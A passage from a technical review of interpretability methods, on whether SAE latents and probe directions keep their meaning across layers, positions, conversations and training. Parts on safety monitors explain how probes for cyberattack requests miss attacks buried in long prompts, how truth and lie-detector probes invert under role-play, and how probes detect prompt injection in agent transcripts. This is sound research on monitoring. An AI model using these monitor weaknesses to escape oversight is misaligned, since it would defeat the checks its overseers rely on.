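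The method also has to account for differences in scale, because activation vectors get longer with depth. Its SAEs set a latent's activity to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and these thresholds grow along with the activations. Balagansky and colleagues multiply each decoder direction by its latent's threshold and divide the encoder weights by the same number, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged but includes the scale in the decoder directions. They call this folding, and it improved the matches.

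SAE Match was tested on Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of about 16,000 latents from Gemma Scope. A language model compared the labels of matched latents along 100 paths through 16 layers, making about 1,600 comparisons. Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the early layers, but the share that did began to rise after layer 10. When matching started from layer 10, 12 or 20, similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers.

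The poor matches in early layers may be partly due to the SAEs. Across the first five layers, the average number of active latents ranges from 59 to 141, and matching improved when the researchers chose SAEs with more even sparsity. But from layer 5 to layer 24 the average stays between 68 and 83, so uneven sparsity probably doesn't explain why matches remained poor until layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues also suggest that early latents more often respond to several unrelated things, which makes their labels unreliable.

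The Gemma Scope dictionaries share a random seed, but the seed doesn't seem to be the main cause of the matches between their latents. If it often produced artificial matches, latents with the same number would tend to match, but Balagansky and colleagues found large errors when they compared latents in their original order.

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) dropped the one-to-one requirement. For each latent, they found the latent with the highest cosine similarity at the previous layer, and also the closest ones in SAEs trained on the outputs of the attention and MLP modules in between. A close match only in the previous residual stream suggests that the feature was carried forward, while one only in a module's output suggests that the module created it.

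Researchers tested these links in Gemma 2 2B by removing the matched predecessors of active latents at layers 6, 12 and 18, on five tokens from each of 35 texts. Removing the closest predecessor switched off the later latent far more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. This is better evidence of persistence than high cosine similarity, because it shows that the later latent often depends on the earlier one. But latents with predecessors in both the residual stream and a module usually stayed on until the researchers removed all of them. The largest group of latents had no active predecessor at all.

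A chain of close matches can still link dissimilar features. If two successive matches each have a cosine of 0.8, the cosine between the first and last directions can be as low as 0.28. Laptev and colleagues traced a layer-12 latent labelled as mentions of London back to earlier latents about fashion. Other researchers had already found that steering strongly with the London latent made the model write about fashion and exhibitions, which was unexpected given its label.

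### Why the counts disagree

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked latents through Gemma Scope and the same GPT-2 SAEs that Balcells and colleagues used. The shared GPT-2 SAEs make it possible to compare two of these methods on the same dictionaries. Cho, Wu and colleagues counted a latent as persisting if its cosine similarity with a latent at the next layer was above 0.3.

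| Model and test | Persisting from layer 0 to 1 | Persisting in later layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, firing correlation of 0.95 (Balcells and colleagues) | under half | about 20% |
| GPT-2 small, cosine of 0.3 (Cho and colleagues) | 13% | 60–70% |
| Gemma 2 2B, cosine of 0.3 (Cho and colleagues) | 17% | over 95% |
| Gemma 2 2B, same label (Balagansky and colleagues) | almost none | rising after layer 10 |

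The thresholds explain much of the gap. Two latents with a correlation of 0.95 share 90% of the variance in their activity, but when two directions have a cosine of 0.3, only 9% of the squared length of one lies along the other. A cosine of 0.3 is well above chance but a weak standard for calling two latents the same.

The first step is unusual because layer 0 of the GPT-2 dictionaries describes the embeddings, before any layer has run. Few latents keep their direction across this step, but the "panic" latent has a correlation of 0.97 with its successor, so a latent can keep detecting the same word even when the coordinates change sharply.

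### One direction for every layer

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the activations of every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate example, so they did not need to match latents between layers. Each latent has the same direction at all depths, but its activity can differ from layer to layer. They expected that, for a given token, a latent would become active at some layer and stay active in later layers.

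The test used 10 million tokens, mainly with Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over the layers. Averaged over latents, this spread was 54% to 88% of the spread for all latents together. The figure would be zero if each latent were active at only one layer. Most latents were therefore active at several layers, and more so in larger models.

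For a single token, however, the variance in the layers at which a latent fired was only about 1% to 10% of that latent's variance over all tokens. Suppose a latent fires only at layer 2 on one token and only at layer 6 on another. The variance in layer is 4 over the two tokens and zero for each token alone, so the percentage would be 0%. If the latent fired equally from layer 2 to layer 6 on both tokens, it would be 100%. The results are much closer to the first case, in which the model uses a direction at different depths for different tokens but doesn't keep it active from layer to layer.

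One possible reason is that the features persist but their directions change between layers. Lawson and colleagues tested this by passing the activations through a tuned lens. Latents then stayed active over somewhat more layers for a single token, but the overall pattern remained. This counts against a shared change of coordinates as the main explanation, although the lens may poorly translate concepts unrelated to the next token.

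The SAE's design may also exaggerate how briefly latents are active. It keeps only the 32 strongest latents at each layer, so a latent can drop to zero because others have grown stronger, even if its own contribution is still in the residual stream. A linear probe has no such cut-off and could still detect that contribution.

### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, instead used a crosscoder, which gives each latent a single activation for the whole stack of layers but lets its direction change from layer to layer.

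First, the encoder combines the activations of all L layers at a token position into one set of latent activities:

z = ReLU(W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ + … + W_L h_L + b),

where ReLU sets negative values to zero and each layer has its own encoder matrix. The decoder then rebuilds every layer from the same activities. Latent i has a separate decoder vector dᵢ,ₗ for each layer l, so

ĥₗ = z₁d₁,ₗ + z₂d₂,ₗ + z₃d₃,ₗ + … + bₗ.

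Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over the layers, plus a sparsity penalty that charges each latent for its activity multiplied by the total length of its decoder vectors:

λ × zᵢ × (‖dᵢ,₁‖ + ‖dᵢ,₂‖ + … + ‖dᵢ,L‖).

Suppose a "French text" latent has an activity of 3 and the decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, 0) at three layers. It contributes (3, 0) to the first layer, (0, 1.5) to the second and nothing to the third. The vectors' lengths sum to 1.5, so its penalty is 3 × 1.5 × λ = 4.5λ. The feature is strongest at the first layer, where its vector is longest, and absent from the third, where the length is zero. Its direction changes completely between the first and second layers, since those two vectors are at right angles.

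Lindsey and colleagues add up the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors, rather than joining the vectors and taking the length of the result, so that the loss is comparable with that of separate SAEs. A latent with vectors of length 1 at two layers is penalised for a total length of 2, as two SAE latents would be. If the vectors were joined, the penalised length would be only 1.41, which would favour latents spread over many layers.

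A crosscoder trained on all the layers of an 18-layer model had a clearly lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, which shows that the layers share a good deal of structure. However, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss as the SAEs.

Most latents had their longest decoder vector at one layer and shorter ones before and after it. Sometimes the decline was sudden, but many latents had substantial vectors at most or all layers. The vectors' directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, yet they drifted considerably even where the vectors stayed long. Some latents kept a fairly steady direction for as long as their vectors were long, while others persisted through the whole model but changed direction rapidly. The evidence consists of plots of randomly chosen latents, with no average angle reported,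 and Lindsey and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

In a further experiment, a crosscoder was trained on the residual stream just before an MLP and on the MLP's output. Many latents appeared in both places, but each latent's directions in the two places were only weakly similar. The MLP may therefore copy features onto new directions, and not just leave them for the skip connection to carry forward.

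### What a crosscoder assumes

Barez and colleagues present crosscoders as a way to separate features that persist unchanged from those that later layers modify. Lindsey and colleagues say explicitly that a crosscoder treats features as the same if they activate on the same data. A crosscoder can't test whether a feature's firing pattern stays the same with depth, because each latent has only one activation per token, shared across layers. If an early feature for the word "bank" and a later one for finance usually occur together, one latent could represent both. Its decoder vector would then change between layers, which would look like a single concept changing direction.

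Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested how far latents really depend on several layers. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models, the largest being Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they computed

coherence = (sum of its dependence on each layer) / (its largest dependence on any layer).

The score runs from 1, for a latent tied to one layer, to 8, for a latent that depends equally on all of them. It was above 7 when calculated from the lengths of the decoder vectors, but only about 2 when calculated from how much the latent's activity changed after one layer's activations were set to zero at the crosscoder's input.

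Demou and colleagues conclude that crosscoders mostly fail to find features that span layers. Their result shows that a long decoder vector is weak evidence that a feature is present at a layer, because it means only that the latent's activity helps to predict that layer's activations. The features themselves may still span more than two layers, despite the low score. If a feature is equally visible at all eight layers, an encoder can read it from one and ignore the rest, and nothing in the training discourages this.

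The alternative method ties the decoder vectors of different layers together and hides random layers during training. It roughly doubled the score and raised the F1 of probes on the latents by 10 to 30 points. The training penalises dependence on a single layer, which partly explains the higher score, so the probe results are stronger evidence that the new latents are useful.

Another solution is to let each latent read from only one layer and reconstruct that layer and the later ones. This also works better for monitoring, because an ordinary crosscoder needs the activations of every layer before it can compute a score. Cross-layer transcoders use a similar design to predict MLP outputs. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), latents that didn't resemble single neurons generally had over 80% of their decoder norm at later layers, in both Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. This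 is unsurprising for early latents, since one that contributed equally to all 16 layers of the Llama model would have over 90% of its decoder norm at later layers.

### Do abstract concepts persist too?

Two latents at neighbouring layers may point the same way but represent different things. Cho and colleagues tested this by comparing the automatically written labels of matched latents. They gave each pair a Z-score, the number of standard deviations by which its cosine exceeded that of random pairs. In GPT-2 small, the average label similarity was 0.682 for strongly persistent pairs (Z-score above 50) and 0.157 for weak pairs (below 5). In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 0.61 and 0.32.

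So a strongly persistent direction usually kept its label. But the strong pairs were overwhelmingly detectors for single words, particularly names such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott".

Two details make the result harder to interpret. The Z-score cutoffs can't be converted into cosines, because in GPT-2's 768 dimensions even identical directions would have a Z-score well under 50 if the baseline were ordinary random vectors. The examples come from layers 5 and 6, where the paper's strict definition finds only two single-word latents per layer, so Cho and colleagues must have used a looser definition when they inspected the pairs.

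Comparing labels also favours word detectors, because two latents for "Cruz" will probably both have "Cruz" in their labels, whereas two latents for a broader concept may have labels with no words in common. Latents with the same label can also behave differently. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes three latents at different layers, all labelled "references to coffee", that fired differently on a text about coffee. One of them responded to the token "coff".

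The persistence of names is weak evidence about whether a concept such as deception persists. A name is already present in the embedding, so every layer can recover it from the token. Deception depends on a statement's purpose and on how the statement relates to what the model has represented as true. No single token contains that information, so the model has to compute it from context, and the feature doesn't exist until it has done so. Once formed, the feature might last for many layers or only until the next computation has used it.

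Persistence alone does not identify the meaningful features either. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) tracked latents in a model of gene activity and found that only 2–3% had a match at the next layer. Among latents from the first layer, 59.6% of the short-lived ones corresponded to known biology, compared with 3.7% of the few that lasted longer. Language models may differ, and some of the latents that did not correspond to known biology may reflect biology that nobody has catalogued.

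Probes for preferences provide better evidence that abstract properties can persist across layers, since they transferred well between layers 29 and 59 of one model. How strongly a model prefers an option is an abstract property because no single word determines it. Researchers could run the same test for deception.

### The same direction in a different role

A feature can keep its direction and firing pattern while its effect on the model changes. Lindsey and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which two features are present by layer L, the MLPs at layers L+2 and L+3 combine them into a third, and all three are present at layer L+4. The first two might be "asks for instructions" and "dangerous chemical", and the third "harmful request", which leads to a refusal. Removing "dangerous chemical" at layer L prevents "harmful request" from forming, so the model may comply. If the same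 direction is removed at layer L+4, the model still refuses, because the components that used the first two features have already run and "harmful request" remains in place. Later components that read the "dangerous chemical" direction may use it for something else.

Real latents change role with depth in a similar way. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that latents in early layers mainly detect patterns in the input, while later ones are more likely to influence the output. One latent fired strongly on the token "primary" but was useless for steering, because at high strength the model just repeated "school".

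Cho and colleagues measured the effect of deleting single-word latents at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B with the Gemma Scope dictionaries, deletion lowered the model's score for the word by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Early deletions caused about seven times as much total disruption in later layers as late ones did, partly because an early latent has more layers after it to disrupt. The researchers also compared different latents at different depths, so they didn't track how a single feature's role changes. The size of the effect depended on which family of SAEs they used, even for the same word in the same model.

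Anyone who intervenes on a feature therefore has to choose layers by testing the intervention's effect, not by finding where the direction persists. Laptev and colleagues tried to stop Gemma 2 2B from writing about physics after a prompt on theoretical physics. Suppressing related latents across several layers worked better than suppressing only the ones they had started with. When they promoted a topic, acting on several layers strengthened it but could make the text less coherent. A monitor that only raises alarms can also read a feature at a layer where the model no longer uses it, provided the feature still fires on the same texts.

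## Whether meaning holds across positions and through a conversation

A monitor that stays at one layer still reads a new vector at every token, and a long conversation has thousands of tokens. Two positions can differ in how much text comes before them and in what they are used for, such as reading a question or giving an answer. They can also differ in what the earlier text has established, for example that the model is playing a character. Any of these differences can change a probe's score, but the score can change without the direction's meaning changing.

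### The first token and the chat format

In ordinary language models, attention carries information only forwards, so the vector at the first position depends only on the first token. Many models begin every text with the same marker, and a probe applied to the vector at that marker would give every text the same score.

Chat models also wrap each message in template tokens, which mark where a turn begins and ends and who is speaking. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in plain text, then applied them to statements inside a chat template. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe from layer 56 still had an AUROC of 0.92, but probes from layers 24 to 30 fell to chance. At layer 56, the template mostly shifted the scores by a constant, so a monitor could have kept the probe's direction but would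 have needed a new threshold.

### From short prompts to very long ones

A probe can fail on long inputs even if its direction keeps its meaning at every token. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and tested them on prompts that combined such a request with whole code repositories. The long benign prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

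| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest attention-weighted average in a ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
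| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Averaging scores over a long prompt can hide a short attack. Suppose an attack takes up 1,000 tokens that each score 5, and the other 899,000 tokens each score −1. The average is −0.99, compared with −1 for a prompt with no attack. Taking the highest moving average avoids this, but longer prompts then have more chances to raise a false alarm. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a peak high enough to raise an alarm, a benign prompt of 1,000 tokens would raise one 0.1% of the time, and a benign prompt of 900,000 tokens would do so 59% of the time.

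The first two probes in the table learn their directions the same way and differ only in how they combine scores. The second probe's success on long attacks therefore suggests that its direction still responds to an attack deep inside a long prompt. The second probe's extra false alarms are harder to interpret, because either stray peaks or a real shift in the activations could cause them.

The ten-token window nearly solved the problem without training on long prompts. Training on them also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. Conversations remained difficult even though the training data included them. The averaging probe missed 63% of attacks that built up over several turns. The moving-average probe missed 5%, but it flagged 75% of benign conversations about security.

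### Before and after an answer

A model has different things to represent just before an answer and at the answer itself. Before answering "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", the model has to prepare the word "No". Once "No" is in the text, the model can represent whether that answer is right. The value along a direction for "the answer will be yes" should be low before the answer, while the value along a direction for "this answer is correct" should be high after it. A probe fitted at one of these positions may therefore fail or reverse at the other, even if nothing else in the conversation has changed.

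Experiments on conversations therefore need to compare the same kind of position each time. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, did this by reading the activations at the answer token, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They gave the model a set of yes/no questions, half with the correct answer "Yes" and half "No". Each question appeared twice, once with "Yes" written in as the model's answer and once with "No". They then fitted a logistic regression to separate right answers from wrong ones, keeping a tenth of the questions for testing.

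Their main measure is the margin, summed over the questions q:

margin = Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)],

where φ is the probe's score. If "No" scores 3 on the question about sound and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5. If the two scores change places, it adds −5. Adding the same number to every score leaves the margin unchanged, so a translation cannot make it negative. A negative margin means that, overall, wrong answers outscore right ones.

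### The opposite-day control

In a first test, Lampinen and colleagues fitted the direction on questions with no earlier text. They then put a short exchange before the held-out questions. In this exchange, the user announces that today is opposite day, the model plays along, and two reversed answers follow. The margin shrank after the announcement and became negative over the next turns. A direction for ethics also flipped, and both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B, a model from another company.

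The directions may have tracked only the answer the situation called for, which is normally the true or ethical one. To remove this confound, the researchers added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training set, still labelled by the real facts. A direction that followed only the expected answer would misclassify these examples, so the regression had to fit a better one.

### How the new direction behaved in conversations

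The researchers then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had written the replies. One, from earlier published research, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model begins by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions, such as the one about sound, but became negative for questions on each conversation's topic.

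The change seems to come more from the role the model is playing than from the subject of the text. The margin also flipped when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings soon alternated with the speaker. Openly fictional stories had much less effect. A story about a civilisation inside the sun changed almost nothing, while one about a conscious model with the same name as the tested model caused a moderate shift.

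After the chakra conversation, the researchers added a user request to review the replies for problems, followed by a self-critical answer. This moved the margin on chakra questions most of the way back, though not above zero.

The inversion was somewhat weaker in the 12B Gemma model, and the 4B model showed little change. The smallest model also makes less use of context, so size itself may not be the reason. In the 27B model, the inversion held at nearly every layer where the probe could reliably read factuality. An unsupervised method, which searches without labels for directions that give consistent answers, failed in a similar way and often scored below chance even on generic questions. But the study covers only a handful of conversations, and it doesn't identify the mechanism.

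The effect of steering could also reverse. The researchers fitted a separate direction at the token just before the model answers "Yes" or "No". With no earlier text, pushing the activations along this direction made the model say yes to chakra questions more often. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it say no more often. The effect did not reverse on the consciousness questions, so one successful test in a long conversation doesn't guarantee success in another.

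### Did the meaning change, or was the label wrong?

These results could mean that the direction represented factuality at first and later came to represent something else. Alternatively, it may always have represented what the current speaker would affirm, in which case "factuality" was the wrong name from the start. With no earlier text, the speaker is a helpful assistant that tries to tell the truth, so what it would affirm is nearly the same as what is factual.

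The model's own answers, which Lampinen and colleagues also measured, don't settle the matter. The table gives the share of questions it answered correctly.

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
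| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

After the chakra conversation, the model got every chakra question wrong, and the margin on those questions was negative. It still answered 95% of general questions correctly, with a positive margin. A direction for "what this speaker would affirm" would produce this pattern. A direction for "what the model treats as true" would also produce it if the conversation had changed what the model treats as true about chakras and the model had answered accordingly. The model's answers and activations changed together, so the data can't show which of the two the direction encodes.

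The opposite-day control doesn't separate them either. Someone playing opposite day knows the real answer and says the reverse, whereas a believer in chakras sincerely says something false. Training on opposite-day examples removes directions that merely track the expected words, but it can leave one that tracks the speaker's sincere opinion.

The generic questions count against the simplest version of the first reading. If the axis had reversed or turned away for all content, the scores for answers about sound in a vacuum would have changed too. The first reading would therefore need the axis to change meaning for chakras but not for physics. The second reading needs no such exception, because a believer in chakras can still know physics. Lampinen and colleagues also lean towards role-play as the explanation, rather than a change in the model's beliefs, because the scores along the axis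 can reverse every time the speaker changes.

An experiment to decide this would need conversations in which the character is right on some questions and wrong on others, because a probe trained only on questions the character gets wrong could score perfectly by reversing the old direction. Researchers would put in both answers to every question, train one truth probe on several such conversations, and test it on a conversation with a new character and topic. If this probe worked there, the model would have a stable truth direction, and the old probe's label would have been wrong. If probes worked only when fitted separately to each conversation, the direction for truth would depend on context. If even separately fitted probes failed, a linear probe could no longer recover truth at that position.

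Directions fitted for the same concept can differ between turns of a conversation. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) fitted a separate direction for agreement at each turn of a discussion. Neighbouring turns had the most similar directions, and similarity rose as the discussion went on. Some of the difference may be estimation error, since the study accepted turns with as few as five examples of agreement or disagreement.

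### Truth probes under role-play

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) came closest to running the deciding experiment in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They asked three models, including Gemma 3 27B, to play 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. They kept only questions that the models answered correctly as assistants and wrongly in character. In the main test, they paired both answers with the character's prompt, so the prompt didn't indicate which answer was true.

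The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. In the last column, the true answer breaks a formatting instruction and the false one follows it. For example, if the instruction is to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, the choices are "(13)" and "[11]".

| Training data for the probe | Each answer under its own prompt | Both answers under the character's prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
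| Statements in plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Chat statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probes with AUROCs of 0.438 and 0.328 tended to rank the character's falsehoods above the truth. All but the last probe in the table also scored falsehoods that obeyed the prompt above truths that disobeyed it. These results support the idea that many truth probes are misnamed. The last probe, which von Klinski and colleagues designed, was trained on examples in which the true answer disobeys the prompt. It still separated truth from falsehood under role-play, with an AUROC of at least 0.900 on each of the three models.

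It is unclear why this probe succeeded on Gemma 3 27B when Lampinen and colleagues' direction inverted, since both were trained on deliberately wrong answers. One difference is that von Klinski and colleagues set up their characters with a short system prompt, whereas the chakra conversation made the model appear to have argued for its claims over many turns. The probe in one study also read the end of the model's turn, while the probe in the other read "Yes" or "No". Von Klinski and colleagues excluded questions that the assistant didn't answer reliably, while Gemma got only 77.8% of the chakra questions right to begin with. Running von Klinski and colleagues' probe on the chakra conversation would be a good next test.

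A probe can pass the known tests and still have the wrong label. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the compliance test and on two others, which separate truth from likelihood and from a character's private beliefs. But its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers were given under the character's prompt.

Sturgeon and colleagues also found a truth direction that stays largely stable under role-play. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures and scored two kinds of falsehood along this direction: those the figure would have believed, such as Darwin on the luminiferous aether, and those the figure would have rejected. For all 15 characters, the prompt raised the scores of believed falsehoods slightly relative to rejected ones, but not into the range of true statements. The direction separating the two kinds of falsehood was almost exactly perpendicular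 to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The statements were in the user's turn, so the character wasn't asserting them, but putting them in the model's own turn made little difference.

Together, the two studies favour the misnaming explanation for short role-play prompts. They leave open whether a long conversation can move even a well-trained truth direction.

### Words that acquire new relations

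A text can also give familiar words new relations to one another. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, arranged unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" on a grid, and gave Llama 3.1 8B a long list of words produced by a random walk between neighbours. The model saw only the list and had to predict a valid next word. The researchers averaged each word's activations over the latest 50 tokens and computed

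energy = sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over neighbouring words i and j.

The energy is low when neighbours on the grid have similar vectors. It fell as the list grew, reaching its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise rapidly. A plot of the two main directions of variation then showed the grid. When a ring replaced the grid, the vectors for "apple" and "orange" were still close together at layer 6 but nearly opposite each other at layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

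The new structure doesn't always replace the old one. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a scrambled order on a ring, the usual weekly cycle stayed in the first two directions of variation, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. A probe for the usual order could therefore keep working while the model followed the scrambled one.

The model may not need this geometry to solve the task. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* suggests a simpler rule, in which the model predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. This rule gives valid answers because consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours. Disabling the attention heads that implement the rule substantially reduced the model's performance.

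Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that both mechanisms are at work. They mixed walks on a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words, and found the two structures in perpendicular subspaces, whereas they would have expected copying to produce a single blend. Their measure of how well the activations fit a ring, where lower values mean a better fit, doesn't support their argument, since it rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the text grew. Stronger evidence comes from an intervention. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations to a ring context moved the model's preference 45% of the way towards the grid, while random vectors had almost no effect.

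*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reproduced the reorganisation in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models, but the models had difficulty using the reorganised representations later. A model may therefore have difficulty using a structure that researchers can recover from its activations.

Changing the order of facts in a text can also show that a direction is mislabeled. Suppose a text begins "Anna lives in Paris. Ben lives in Rome." The difference between the activations for a question about Anna and those for a question about Ben might be labeled a "Ben" direction. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) found that this kind of difference reverses when the two facts swap places. It separates the first fact mentioned from the second, whoever they are about, so "second fact mentioned" would be a more stable label. The reversal appeared in all 14 models tested,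 though the weakest reversal had a cosine of only −0.44, where −1 would be a perfect reversal.

### What SAEs assume about time

Researchers choose a probe's label, but an SAE also has assumptions about text built into its training. An ordinary SAE encodes each token separately and adds up the sparsity penalties over all tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, interpret the penalty as a prior, a probability for each set of latent activities before the data come in. If a penalty of λR(z) corresponds to a probability proportional to e^(−λR(z)), adding the penalties means multiplying the probabilities:

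P(z₁, z₂, …, z_T) ∝ e^(−λR(z₁)) × e^(−λR(z₂)) × … × e^(−λR(z_T)).

The prior is a product of identical factors, one for each token. Under this prior, latents at different tokens are independent, and the expected number of active latents is the same at token 5 as at token 500.

The statistics of real activations are non-stationary, meaning they change with position in the text. Lubana and colleagues estimated how many independent directions of variation the activations have at each position, and found that the number rises steadily through a text. The correlation between activations a fixed distance apart also depends on where in the text they are. Both measures stayed nearly flat in artificial data with constant statistics.

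The activations at the preceding 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation. Some of this is expected by chance, because 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance of a random vector with 2,304 entries, the length used in Gemma 2 2B. The rest reflects dependence on context.

Non-stationarity can arise even when every direction keeps its meaning, because late tokens may carry more concepts than early ones. But it can still make an SAE's latents unreliable. If a late token needs more latents than a TopK SAE allows, a latent can be inactive even though the model still represents its concept, as in the SAE trained on every layer at once. An SAE with an ordinary sparsity penalty can instead activate more latents when the reduction in error outweighs the added penalty.

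Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts:

activation ≈ part predictable from earlier tokens + new part.

An attention module computes the predictable part from the preceding text, and only the new part has to be sparse. On Gemma 2 2B, the method rebuilt activations about as accurately as standard SAEs. The predictable part made up roughly 80% of the reconstruction by vector length but explained only 11–17% of the variance on its own, compared with about 65% for the new part. Much of the predictable part therefore seems to be a large component that changes slowly.

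This slow component carries information that standard SAEs tend to scatter. In stories, it stayed similar within an event and changed at the boundary between events. In chats, it separated the user's tokens from the assistant's, so it also reflects a position's role. The method worked less well in a late layer of a Llama model, where the new part came to dominate during training.

### How long a latent's signal lasts

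Some of the slow information lies along the directions of ordinary SAE latents, even after the latents themselves have stopped firing. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how strongly later activations still point along a latent's direction. For a delay of τ tokens, they defined

R(τ) = (average reading τ tokens after firing − overall average) / (average reading at firing − overall average).

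If the overall average is 1, the reading when the latent fires is 5, and the reading ten tokens later is 2, then R(10) = 0.25. The signal faded much faster for some latents than for others. It lasted longer in real documents than in texts made of sentences from unrelated documents, so part of it depends on the text staying on one subject.

Their Persistent SAE learns a separate rate of decay for each latent. The latent's state h combines its previous state with its new activity a:

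hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ.

Without new activity, a state halves after one token when λ = 0.5 and after 69 tokens when λ = 0.99. Training gave most latents short timescales, and these responded to local patterns such as letters or parts of words. The slowest 1% more often responded to broad subjects such as the topic of an exam question. The method adds one parameter per latent, about 16,000 in total, while the attention module in Temporal Feature Analysis has roughly a billion.

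Luo and colleagues applied the method to prompt injection, in which an email or web page contains instructions meant to hijack an AI agent. They replayed agents' transcripts through Gemma 2 2B and trained probes at the end of the untrusted text, then tested the same probes up to 350 tokens later. Probes on standard SAE latents and on fast latents worked best at first, but their performance then fell towards chance. Probes on the slow latents' states kept a clearer signal.

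Part of this advantage comes from the tool, because the tool's state carries old activity forward even if the model's activations no longer contain it. A monitor could achieve something similar by storing its earlier scores. But pushing Gemma's activations along the slow latents' directions had the largest effect on Gemma's answer when it was asked whether an injection had occurred. This suggests that Gemma can use those directions long after the injected text, though a different model produced the transcript.

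## How features form and move during pretraining

Unlike a conversation, pretraining changes the model's weights, so the same sentence produces different activations at every checkpoint. Most studies of this process use the Pythia models, which each have 154 public checkpoints over 143,000 training steps. Each step covers about 2 million tokens, so step 1,000 comes after roughly 2 billion tokens.

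Researchers can track a labelled concept through pretraining by fitting a probe at each checkpoint and comparing the results. To track an SAE latent, they first have to decide which latent at a later checkpoint counts as the same one. The three main ways of doing this are each prone to a different error.

### Three ways to follow a latent

The method that needs the least compute is to start each SAE from the weights of the previous one, so that latent 500 at one checkpoint is the starting point for latent 500 at the next. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, call this SAE-Track. In one example, they trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens and most of the later ones on only 15 million. But inherited weights tend to keep latents close to their earlier directions, so directions may look more stable than they are. A latent can also keep its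 number after its meaning has changed, and old latents may take up capacity that new features need. As a check, Xu and colleagues ran the process backwards from the final SAE and found the same overall pattern.

A crosscoder can also link checkpoints instead of layers. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 Pythia checkpoints at once. A latent's decoder vector can differ between checkpoints, so the crosscoder can follow a feature however much its direction rotates. But a feature whose firing pattern changes may be split across several latents. Ge and colleagues found three latents that all respond to long passages of repeated text, each during a different stretch of training. Larger dictionaries contained more latents of this kind, although after step 2,000 almost exactly one was in use at each checkpoint. Anyone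 counting new and lost latents would therefore record several appearances and disappearances for what is arguably one concept.

The third way is to train a separate SAE at each checkpoint and match the latents afterwards. *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) does this. Because the SAEs are trained independently, many latents would lack a match even if the model hadn't changed. How many depends on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, about 64% of latents were stable across seeds when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could.

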